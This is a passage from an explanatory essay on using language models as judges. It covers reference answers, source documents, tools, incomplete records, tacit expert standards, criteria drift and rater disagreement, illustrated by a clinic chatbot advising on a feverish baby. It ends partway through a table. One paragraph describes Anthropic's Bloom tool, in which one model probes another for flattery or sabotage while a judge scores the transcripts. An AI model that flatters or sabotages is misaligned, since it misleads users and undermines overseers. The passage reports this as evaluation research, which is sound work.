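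A system can also get worse if it acts on criticism from a judge that lacks the necessary facts. Kumar and colleagues had two open models revise their answers to prompts with checkable constraints, such as a word limit. After feedback from a judge that saw only the answer, the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%, and an exact list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. Hiding the whole task from the judge is an extreme test, but feedback did nearly as much damage when the judge saw the user's request without the constraints.

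### Solving a problem and comparing with a solution

The simplest fact to add to a judge's prompt is the correct answer. In an early test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and counted a failure whenever it called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed on 14 of the 20 comparisons with the default prompt, on 6 with an instruction to reason first, and on 3 with a reference answer in the prompt.

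The reference answers came from GPT-4 itself, which had solved each problem separately beforehand. The prompt therefore gave the model only what it could already work out, so the result isn't evidence for adding information. Zheng and colleagues note that GPT-4 misjudged some problems it could solve, because the answers it was judging misled it. With only ten problems, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance.

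A model's own answer is also an unreliable reference. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4's reference answers to the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or used invalid reasoning. They corrected these and added 160 new business and finance questions written by professionals. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each answer got three human verdicts on whether it was correct. Five of these models then acted as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

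The table gives the kappa between three of the judges and the experts when the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

| Judge | Its own answer to the question was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
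| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Writing its own reference helped each judge on questions it could answer. On the others, it had no effect or made the grading worse, because the judge was comparing both answers with a mistake. An expert's reference restored most of the agreement on those questions, so although they are probably harder to grade, that can't be the main reason for the low agreement.

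The reference needs to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa across the five judges was 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answers as references and 0.69 with answers written by the experts, a difference within the uncertainty. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain an error, so an unchecked reference can be worse than none. Checking an answer usually takes much less time than writing one, and each question in the finance set, with its answer, had taken about an hour to prepare.

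Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured the effect of references on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect answer that at least two people had checked. Some of the judges' accuracies were:

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
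| Qwen3 32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

The 4B model with a reference did much better than a model almost 60 times its size without one, because comparing two answers is usually easier than solving the problem. The reference didn't help the smallest model, so a judge still has to be capable enough to compare the answers.

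Comparing an answer with a reference isn't always easy, either. Judges wrongly rejected answers that listed the right values in a different order or gave an equivalent but unsimplified formula. On a harder set of 1,000 answers, the best judges reached 87.9% accuracy, and GPT-4o's 72.6% barely beat the 70.9% that a judge would get by rejecting everything. These figures overstate how hard the task normally is, because Yan and colleagues picked answers on which five particular judges had split three to two. At most three of those judges could be right about each answer, so the five could average no more than 60% on the verdicts used to pick them.

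### One acceptable answer among many

Unlike most mathematics problems, a parent's question has many right answers. In the reference reply, the nurse tells the mother to call the clinic now. The nurses may find "Take her to the out-of-hours doctor this evening" just as acceptable, though it shares little with the reference.

Kumar and colleagues found that a reference can do real harm in such cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for factual errors in summaries of news articles, with or without the article and a reference summary that a person had written:

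| The judge also sees | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The reference was accurate but mentioned only some of the article's facts. The judge apparently treated a true sentence as unsupported if the reference had left it out, even when it could have confirmed the sentence from the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts takes less work than searching an article. They didn't test that explanation, and they tried only one judge and one set of summaries.

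On questions with a single correct answer, the same judge did better with the reference answer (0.919) than with the background text that contained the answer (0.852). Some of this advantage is trivial, since a correct answer repeats the reference almost word for word. But the judge also caught more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the background text (85%).

Even factual questions can have correct answers that the reference omits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that reference-based judging made 71 errors on 624 answers, and 66 were overly strict rejections, mostly where the references were incomplete. On 26 answers that the reference-based labels had marked wrong but people judged correct, judges with only the references averaged 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78. Those 26 were chosen because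 the references had failed on them, so the gap is larger than it would be on ordinary answers. A match with the reference is still good evidence that an answer is right, but answers that don't match should be checked again.

The prompt can also specify how the judge should use the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports only modest gains from adding a reference with little guidance, and proposes more explicit instructions. One version mainly instructs the judge to pick the output closer to the reference in meaning and style. That would be a bad instruction for the clinic, whose judge should require the same urgency as the nurse's reply and ignore other differences. Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment suggested that a specific criterion can provide much of the benefit of a reference, and here the criterion identifies which part of the reference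 matters.

### References that contradict the judge's beliefs

Putting a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers in four sets of questions with other names or terms that contradicted what the judge had learned. The judges then graded one answer that matched the new reference and one that didn't. Since their task was to grade against the reference, the matching answer should have passed even if it was false.

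On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that ignored the new reference would score 0%, because it would accept the old answer and reject the new one. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, close to the results for GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen3 30B. The most common error was to reject an answer that matched the new reference. These judges seem to have accepted an answer only when the reference and their training both supported it.

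When the replacement was an answer the judge would have given itself, the drop nearly disappeared, so the judges could do the task. Lee and colleagues then tried different prompts with GPT-4o to reduce the drop. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced it on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Graded examples left it almost unchanged at 49.2, and asking for reasoning increased it to 66.2, apparently because the judge used the reasoning to justify its own answer. With more plausible replacements, though, reasoning reduced the drop slightly, from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

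Their results don't support their claim that this is a fundamental limitation of judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B did far better than the ordinary one. The problem looks like a weakness of particular models that is largely gone in newer ones, at least for short factual answers.

Whether a judge should always defer to the reference is also debatable. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges notice a wrong reference, overrule it and grade the answer correctly. If 15 of 40 references were faulty, as in MT-Bench, a judge that always deferred would reject many correct answers. The clinic's ban on giving doses is different because the clinic decides what its chatbot may say. A judge may know the right dose of paracetamol, but it doesn't know the clinic's policy better than the clinic does. The prompt could tell the judge to apply the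 clinic's rules as written, but to report a reference that appears to contain a factual mistake instead of silently following or ignoring it.

### Long records

The facts that decide a verdict may fit in one line, as an appointment does, or they may be spread over a long document, a folder of code or hours of conversation. When they are spread out, the judge has to find them and weigh them against each other.

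How well judges use a source varies widely with the material. When Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge summaries of long documents, adding the document to the prompt raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. In another experiment, they cut the source down to the three sentences nearest each claim, which was 11% of the text. The judge found almost as many errors as with the whole source (91% against 93%) but raised slightly more false alarms. Mixing the source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall, the share of errors found, by 2 to 5 points. Giving the judge the wrong source was much worse, and raised false alarms on error-free answers from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer. A model decided which of the judge's complaints matched a real error, so these recall figures are less certain than the accuracies.

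Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors. The clinic could do the same with a long conversation by asking the judge to quote the line where the mother gives the baby's age.

Judging an answer on several qualities against a source document is harder than checking one claim. ContextualJudgeBench, published by Xu, Bansal and colleagues in 2025, has 2,000 pairs of answers based on supplied documents. The judge must put faithfulness to the documents ahead of completeness, and completeness ahead of brevity. Each pair is shown in both orders, and the judge must pick the right answer both times. OpenAI's o1, the best judge they tested, did so on only about 55% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

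PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), asks AI agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. Its judge grades whole code repositories against a detailed rubric for each paper, one requirement at a time. Because a repository may be too long for the prompt, the judge first ranks the files by relevance to the requirement and then reads the top ten. Measured against human grades on a separate set of submissions, a version based on o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83 at about $66 per paper, much cheaper than expert grading, which took many hours per submission. But if the deciding line of code is outside those ten files, the judge can't take it into account, and rewording the requirement will help only if it improves the ranking.

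Safety researchers use judges on long transcripts too. Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, has one model test another for a chosen behaviour, such as flattery or sabotage, while a judge scores the transcripts. Anthropic's staff labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched the labels best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.93. A judge with a high rank correlation can still put the cut-off for "behaviour present" in the wrong place.

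Long records are much less of an obstacle for newer models. GPT-5.4, for example, judged Peng and colleagues' long coding records almost as accurately as people did, though the criteria were clear and each record contained the evidence needed to judge them.

### Evidence that exists only after someone acts

Some facts aren't in any document yet. The judge can't be sure that a program works without running it, or that a link in the chatbot's reply leads to the right page without opening it. A judge that only reads text has to predict the result, and reasoning for longer only refines the prediction.

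The people who build the evaluation can gather this evidence in advance. PaperBench runs each submission on a fresh machine before grading, so that its judge can read what the code produced. The judge can also collect evidence itself. It takes an action, such as a search or a command, reads the result r and chooses the verdict that maximises p(y | I, R, D, x, r; θ). The weights are still frozen, but r can contain information that is in neither the weights nor the original prompt.

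In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues tested a judge that gathers its own evidence. They gave three AI coding agents 55 development tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving a chart to a particular file. The judge, also an agent, mapped the project, found and read the files relevant to each requirement, and then decided whether the coding agent had met it. Its verdicts matched the consensus of three human experts about 90% of the time, against about 70% for an ordinary judge. It judged all the work in about two hours for $31, while the human experts took 86 hours and cost about $1,300. These are raw agreement rates, which can be high partly because many requirements are clearly unmet. Much of the gain also came from finding the right files among those already in the project.

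Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that compares two answers and can gather new evidence by searching the web to check factual statements or running code to test programs and calculations. The tools improved its agreement with the correct labels in many cases but not all, and a simple change to the prompt could also make a large difference. Tools probably help least where the model would have been right anyway, since each extra step is another chance to go wrong.

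Training can teach a judge to use tools better. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges that write and run code while they reason. These judges beat reasoning judges without tools by up to 6.4 points on scoring and 7.7 on comparisons. Because training changed the judges' weights, the results don't show how much a prompted judge would gain from the same tools.

For the clinic, the useful tool would be a search of the appointment system. The judge could look up the baby, find a visit at 9:40 that morning and accept the reply. But if the search returned nothing, the judge couldn't tell whether the visit never happened or nobody recorded it.

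### Added context that misleads

A record with gaps can make a judge worse than having no record at all. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, which newer standards often replace. The judge had to catch answers that cited a standard after its replacement had come out. It always saw both documents' titles, dates and summaries, with direct statements of the replacement removed from the summaries. In some versions of the test, it also saw a line from a record of replacements.

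With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faulty citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. On those 24, the judges caught:

| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
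| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record, and they usually passed the faulty answer without comment. Adding the true statement "no replacement recorded" to the record made little difference. These are recent models, and their greater reliance on the prompt is a drawback here. GPT-5 followed false references almost perfectly in Lee and colleagues' tests, and a judge that did the same with this record would accept outdated citations.

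Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements led three of them to catch nearly all the faults that the unqualified record had made them miss. The warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had only amended, the same number as with no record, compared with none with the unqualified record. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a return to judging from the documents alone, but that seems only partly right. Their totals show that every warned judge still caught all 24 faults for which the record listed a replacement, whereas with the documents alone the judges had caught between 18 and 23 of them. The warned judges therefore seem to have trusted the record when it listed a replacement and discounted it when it didn't.

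When the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of possible findings, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults. The other judges rarely or never did. An output format that offers only "accept" and "reject" may hide that a judge has detected a contradiction.

Other people's opinions can also distort a verdict. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, studied systems in which several AI agents discuss a question before one gives the final answer. Six judges rated the same final answers from 1 to 5, once without other opinions and once with the views of six named "people" who were all right, all wrong or divided.

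Seeing these views changed the ratings of identical answers, and the direction depended on the judge. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when the peers were right and lower ones when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the reverse, perhaps because an answer looks better beside obvious mistakes. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. The study's analysis doesn't include whether an answer agreed with the peers, so it can't show whether a judge was following them. Another limitation is that four of the six judges are small, older models.

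Giving the judges the correct answer helped much more than giving them the discussion. It raised the four open judges' average score for known correct answers from 3.91 to 4.90 and lowered their average for known wrong answers from 2.32 to 1.60. Part of that improvement is trivial, since the correct answers being rated were the same as the reference, but this doesn't explain the lower scores for wrong answers.

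If the mother writes that her own mother and two friends think the fever is nothing to worry about, those opinions belong in the conversation that the chatbot reads. The judge needs the baby's age and temperature, the clinic's rule, the appointment record and an account of which visits the record leaves out. It also needs a third verdict, "can't tell", that sends the reply to a nurse. If a doctor outside the clinic saw the baby that morning, a judge that didn't know about the gaps would reject a true statement that she had been seen, because the record has no entry for the visit. A warning about gaps might instead lead it to accept that statement when nobody had seen her.

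## Standards that cannot be fully stated in advance

A judge can have every fact about the seven-week-old and still lack the standard it needs for a verdict. This could happen at the clinic in three ways.

The nurses hold a standard that none of them has put into words. Suppose the chatbot replies, "A doctor should see her today, though I'm sure it's nothing." This meets all three of the clinic's criteria, but every nurse would reject it because a tired mother may hear only the reassurance.

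Another night, at eleven o'clock, the chatbot replies, "She needs to see a doctor today." The head nurse wrote the criterion about seeing a doctor the same day without thinking about late messages. She had no standard for them until she read this reply, and she now decides that the rule should say "within a few hours".

A third reply tells the mother to take the baby to a doctor at once and adds that meningitis is one possible cause. One nurse thinks mentioning meningitis will get the mother to go, and another thinks it will frighten her needlessly. Both nurses are experienced and neither is likely to change her mind, so the judge has no single verdict to match.

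### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For instance, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. If expert judgement works the same way, even a careful rubric will leave part of it out.

A model judge can sometimes apply a standard that the prompt doesn't spell out, because the model has also learned a great deal that nobody has written down as rules. Murugadoss and colleagues found that the word "fluency" alone worked as well as a full definition. Leaving a standard unstated becomes a problem when the experts' standard differs from the model's.

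Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, looked for such differences with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 questions for each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. The experts and a GPT-4 judge then chose the better answer to each question and explained their choices. Ten lay people per field later chose between the same pairs of answers.

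| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |

The evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks. The judge's rates are all multiples of 4%, so they probably count each of the 25 questions once. If so, the expert persona gained only one question in each field. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between experts and lay people, but the difference between 20 matches out of 25 and 15 or 16 could easily be due to chance. Their test presumably counted each person's answers separately.

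One psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. A dietitian wanted a warning that a ketogenic diet can be dangerous for someone with diabetes. The judge often missed problems like these. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred answers that a client could understand.

But the experts stated these objections in plain words as soon as someone asked them to explain a choice. The judge's prompt didn't include their standards, but it might have been possible to add them. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current models would probably catch more of the factual errors.

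### Lawyers' rubrics and lawyers' preferences

If experts know more than they can tell, a rubric written by experts should fail to reproduce experts' own preferences. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores with preferences, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause in the client's favour. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for each task at three levels of quality, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth, precision and judgement. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with an expert-written rubric or compared the same three in pairs.

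The lawyers' comparisons favoured the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and their rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, with 50% expected by chance. A comparison also took less than half as long as rubric scoring (a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7). When Yang and colleagues pooled all the verdicts on each task, the order from comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the order from rubrics. This second gap looks larger partly because each task has only three levels to rank, so swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

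The rubrics failed mostly by giving documents from different levels the same points, which happened in about three quarters of the criterion-level comparisons. When the points differed, the better document usually got more.

Two other results count against the possibility that unspoken expertise explains why comparisons did better. The better documents were usually longer, so lawyers judged 300 more pairs in which the researchers had reversed which document was longer. If length helps a document as much as shortness hurts it, about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would leave a win rate of about 56%, barely above the rubrics' 54%. This probably overcorrects, since a thorough legal document often has to be long. The comparisons' advantage also appeared at every level of experience and was smallest among the most senior lawyers, who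 should have the most unspoken knowledge.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell tacit expertise apart from weak rubrics. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. It also objects that the instructions raised or lowered every quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference that rubrics record well.

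All eight model judges that Yang and colleagues tested also had higher win rates with comparisons than with rubrics. But the correlation between GPT-5.4's rankings and the lawyers' was still only 0.375 when both used comparisons, and 0.200 when both used rubrics. With rubrics, GPT-5.4 gave the better documents more positive points and then cancelled them out with deductions for faults.

A better test would let the lawyers rewrite the rubric after comparing some documents, and then use it on new ones. If the new rubric reproduced their preferences, the lawyers could state their standard and just hadn't written it down. If it still failed after several serious rewrites, Polanyi's claim would have real support here.

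### Criteria that form during grading

The head nurse's change of mind about late messages is an example of what Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call criteria drift. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's outputs. EvalGen works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests yes/no criteria. The developer can edit or delete them and add others.
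2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check is either a short program or a prompt for a judge.
3. While the candidates run, the developer marks some of the outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best fits those marks.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks fit, and the developer can start again with new criteria.

Developers can also choose to grade at least five outputs before they see any criteria. EvalGen measures the fit as

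alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

where C is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject and F is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject.

Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that picks criteria without human help. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones, so alignment was 0.66 for EvalGen and 0.54 for SPADE. On information extracted from medical calls, both sets caught only 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of the researchers graded every output, so they may already have known what tended to go wrong.

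The researchers then watched nine people who had built products with language models use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. The model under test had to identify up to three well-known people or things in a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Six participants began by asking for suggested criteria, one by writing a criterion, and two by grading outputs.

Most participants liked the suggestions as a starting point but were less sure of the finished checks. Ratings of how well the checks matched participants' grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues mainly attribute the low ratings to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to start grading to find out what those criteria were.

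Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of these two also said twice that they had given a bad mark only to be consistent with earlier grades.

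Grading could also reveal that two people meant different things by the same criterion. Everyone wanted a rule against hashtags. One participant meant that the model shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another only wanted the # sign removed. EvalGen gave both a program that looked for the # sign, which was right for the second and wrong for the first. No number of good and bad marks could have fixed this, because all the candidate programs were based on the same misreading.

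Shankar and colleagues' study can't establish their conclusion that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs. The participants had less than an hour with a task that most of them hadn't chosen, and anyone new to a task will discover criteria while doing it. A nurse who has answered calls about feverish babies for twenty years would probably change her criteria less often. Shankar and colleagues reply that more time wouldn't settle the criteria, because the changes depended on how the model behaved. This is plausible for failures that only a chatbot would produce, and replacing the chatbot's model could bring new failures of this kind.

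Even a little drift causes two problems for a rubric fixed beforehand. The rubric has no criterion for a failure that nobody foresaw, so the judge falls back on its own standard or passes the reply. The labels used to check the judge can also be out of date. Suppose the head nurse grades 100 replies and changes her standard after the sixtieth, and the new standard would reverse 15% of her verdicts. A judge that applies her new standard perfectly disagrees with nine of the first 60 labels and scores 91%, while one that applies her old standard perfectly disagrees with six of the last 40 and scores 94%. The clinic would pick the wrong judge unless she regraded the first 60 replies.

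Changes to criteria aren't always improvements, either. The rule about late messages improved because the nurse thought of a baby waiting until morning, but the participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule were adapting to what the model could do. The clinic's nurses might likewise get used to advice to wait two days if they read it often enough.

### When competent people disagree

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items that a rater could reasonably rate in more than one way. It can arise because the item lacks context or because the definition of what people are rating is incomplete. This is different from a case where two nurses are each sure of opposite verdicts, but a form that allows only one answer makes the two situations look alike.

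Let a be the share of nurses who find only "accept" reasonable, b the share who find both verdicts reasonable, and f the chance that a nurse in the second group picks "accept" when she has to choose. The share of nurses who accept the reply is then

P(accept) = a + fb

Suppose 60% of the nurses accept it. This could mean that 60% find only "accept" reasonable and 40% find only "reject" reasonable. It could also mean that 20% find only "accept" reasonable, and the other 80% find both reasonable and pick by tossing a coin (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6). In the first case the nurses are divided, while in the second none of them would object to acceptance. Asking more nurses wouldn't distinguish the cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers reveal what raters find reasonable only if the form has an option for every possible combination, such as "accept", "reject" and "either".

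Forced answers can also make the clinic choose the wrong judge. In this made-up example, the nurses accept every reply on which they find both verdicts reasonable:

| Verdicts the nurses find reasonable | Replies | Forced label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "accept" | 60 | Accept | Accepts 60 | Accepts 58 |
| Only "reject" | 20 | Reject | Rejects 10 | Rejects 20 |
| Either | 20 | Accept | Accepts 20 | Rejects 20 |

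Judge A matches 90 of the forced labels and judge B matches 78, so A scores higher on the usual check. But A passes ten replies that every nurse considers unacceptable, while B passes none. If either verdict counts as correct on the last 20 replies, A still scores 90% but B scores 98%, because most of B's apparent errors were stricter verdicts on replies where strictness was reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues found a case of this in an expanded version of their study, with eight models and 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge when raters could mark every reasonable answer. With forced labels, it ranked seventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, although Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with human ones than Mistral Small's. That is the largest loss the researchers report, so the usual check often does less harm.

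If raters can mark a reply "either", the clinic must decide what to do with those replies. It might block any reply that a nurse could reasonably reject, while a company ranking chatbots might count such replies as acceptable. But nurses could also use "either" to avoid hard decisions, and a high score on a set full of such labels is weak evidence that the judge is good. Extra labels also make the judge's task harder. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade pupils' science answers with two, three or five labels. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Adding only one label would presumably lower both by less.

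Physicians also often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They said yes 77% of the time, so a rough calculation gives a kappa of only about 0.37. They disagreed on 25.8% of cases involving criteria about emergency referrals, which resemble the clinic's fever rule.

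Differences in how strict the physicians are explain little of this disagreement. In a statistical model of the labels, the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation and the criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to inconsistency and to physicians reacting differently to particular cases. But their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes ordinary differences between good and bad replies, on which the physicians agree. Judging by the overall rate of disagreement, these differences make up a little over a quarter of the remainder.

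Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that medicine has no clear answer, they disagreed on 13.4%. Some disagreements that look like differences of opinion may therefore come from missing facts, and a better record could settle them. However, the comparison apparently doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying, and some criteria are harder to apply than others. The type of uncertainty also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

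In 94.1% of the cases only two physicians gave a verdict, and no physician saw the same case twice. A split could therefore mean that the two firmly disagreed, or that one would have answered differently the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading of borderline samples only 53% of the time. Averaging several verdicts will help if the clinic's nurses are inconsistent in this way, but if they firmly disagree about mentioning meningitis, an average only hides the fact that somebody has to choose between their views.

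Disagreement among physicians also limits how high a judge can score, though the limit is probably above the macro F1 of 0.709 that HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1, reached. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement explains why that score was no higher. If two physicians judged each case, with the rates of yes answers and splits given above, one physician scored against the other would reach about 0.68. A judge that was right on every unanimous case would reach between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on its answers to the split cases. GPT-4.1 therefore did about as well as a physician and could still improve on the cases where physicians agree.

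### Contrasting cases, examples and revision

Experts can often state more of their standard when they compare two outputs. A nurse who compares "A doctor should see her today" with a version ending "though I'm sure it's nothing" can quickly say what is wrong with the second. The clinic can then add a criterion that the reply must not play down its advice. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, one of the participants who began by grading found rules that weren't in the prompt this way.

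This method takes expert time. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* spent 242 hours on their verdicts alone, without having to turn their preferences into new criteria, and the researchers valued that time at about $48,500. The method also reveals only differences present in the chosen pairs. A nurse's explanation may not be her real reason for preferring a reply, so the clinic should test each new criterion on replies she hasn't discussed.

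If the nurses can't explain a preference, the clinic can show the judge their verdicts as demonstrations. Some participants in the EvalGen study wanted to do this with the outputs they had graded, but Shankar and colleagues didn't test it. A few verdicts without reasons fit many rules, though pairs from either side of a boundary, like those GUIDE selects, rule out more of them. But nobody can read the resulting standard and check it, and when the nurses change their minds, the old examples will still steer the judge toward their earlier standard.

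Asking the judge to compare replies avoids having to say how good a reply must be. *SoK* reports that, on US law exams, a judge that compared answers using the rubric did as well as one that scored them using the rubric. The better of two replies may still be dangerous, so the clinic would need to compare each new reply with a fixed one that only just passes. The review describes a similar idea, comparing answers against fixed anchors and giving a reason for each criterion, as untested.

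The clinic can also revise the rubric whenever a reply exposes a gap. Changing "the same day" to "within a few hours" takes a minute, but the nurses then have to regrade every earlier reply that the change might affect. Regrading 300 replies at two minutes each takes ten hours. Scores from before and after the change aren't comparable, so an apparent improvement in the chatbot may come from the rubric's new wording. To limit this work, the nurses could read a varied sample of real replies before writing the first version, then collect proposed changes and make them together at set times, except for gaps that put babies at risk, which should be fixed right away.

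None of this settles the dispute about meningitis, since both nurses can already state their standards clearly. The clinic can let the judge accept either version, send such replies to a nurse, or have its senior doctor make a rule. A rule gives the judge a verdict to match but overrules a competent nurse. Somebody also had to choose the cut-off at three months and 38 °C, because a baby of thirteen weeks with a temperature of 37.9 °C is hardly different from one a week younger and a tenth of a degree hotter.

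## Using human labels outside the prompt: training the judge or correcting its totals

If the clinic's nurses have graded a thousand replies, only a few will fit in the prompt as demonstrations, and tuning the rubric against the rest keeps only what can be put into words. The clinic can also use the grades outside the prompt. One way is to fine-tune the judge, which means continuing the model's training on the nurses' verdicts:

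θ′ = arg max Σ log p(yᵢ | I, R, xᵢ; θ), over all weights θ

Here yᵢ is the nurses' verdict on reply xᵢ. Training changes the judge's weights θ to make those verdicts likely. Alternatively, we can keep the judge unchanged and use the verdicts to estimate how far off its totals are.

### Trained scorers against prompted models

Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, compared the two approaches on school biology. Israeli pupils explained in Hebrew why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder, and an expert marked each answer for the presence of ten ideas. The researchers trained a small language model, DictaBERT, on 669 pupils' graded answers, with a separate classifier for each idea and question. Three large models instead got scoring instructions and ten graded examples per idea, and the researchers took the majority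 of three verdicts. The table gives the average number of ideas, out of ten, that each scorer marked differently from the expert on 152 new pupils' answers:

| Scorer | Smoking, all levels | Smoking, 6 ideas present | Smoking, all 10 present | Anaemia, all levels | Anaemia, 6 ideas present | Anaemia, all 10 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
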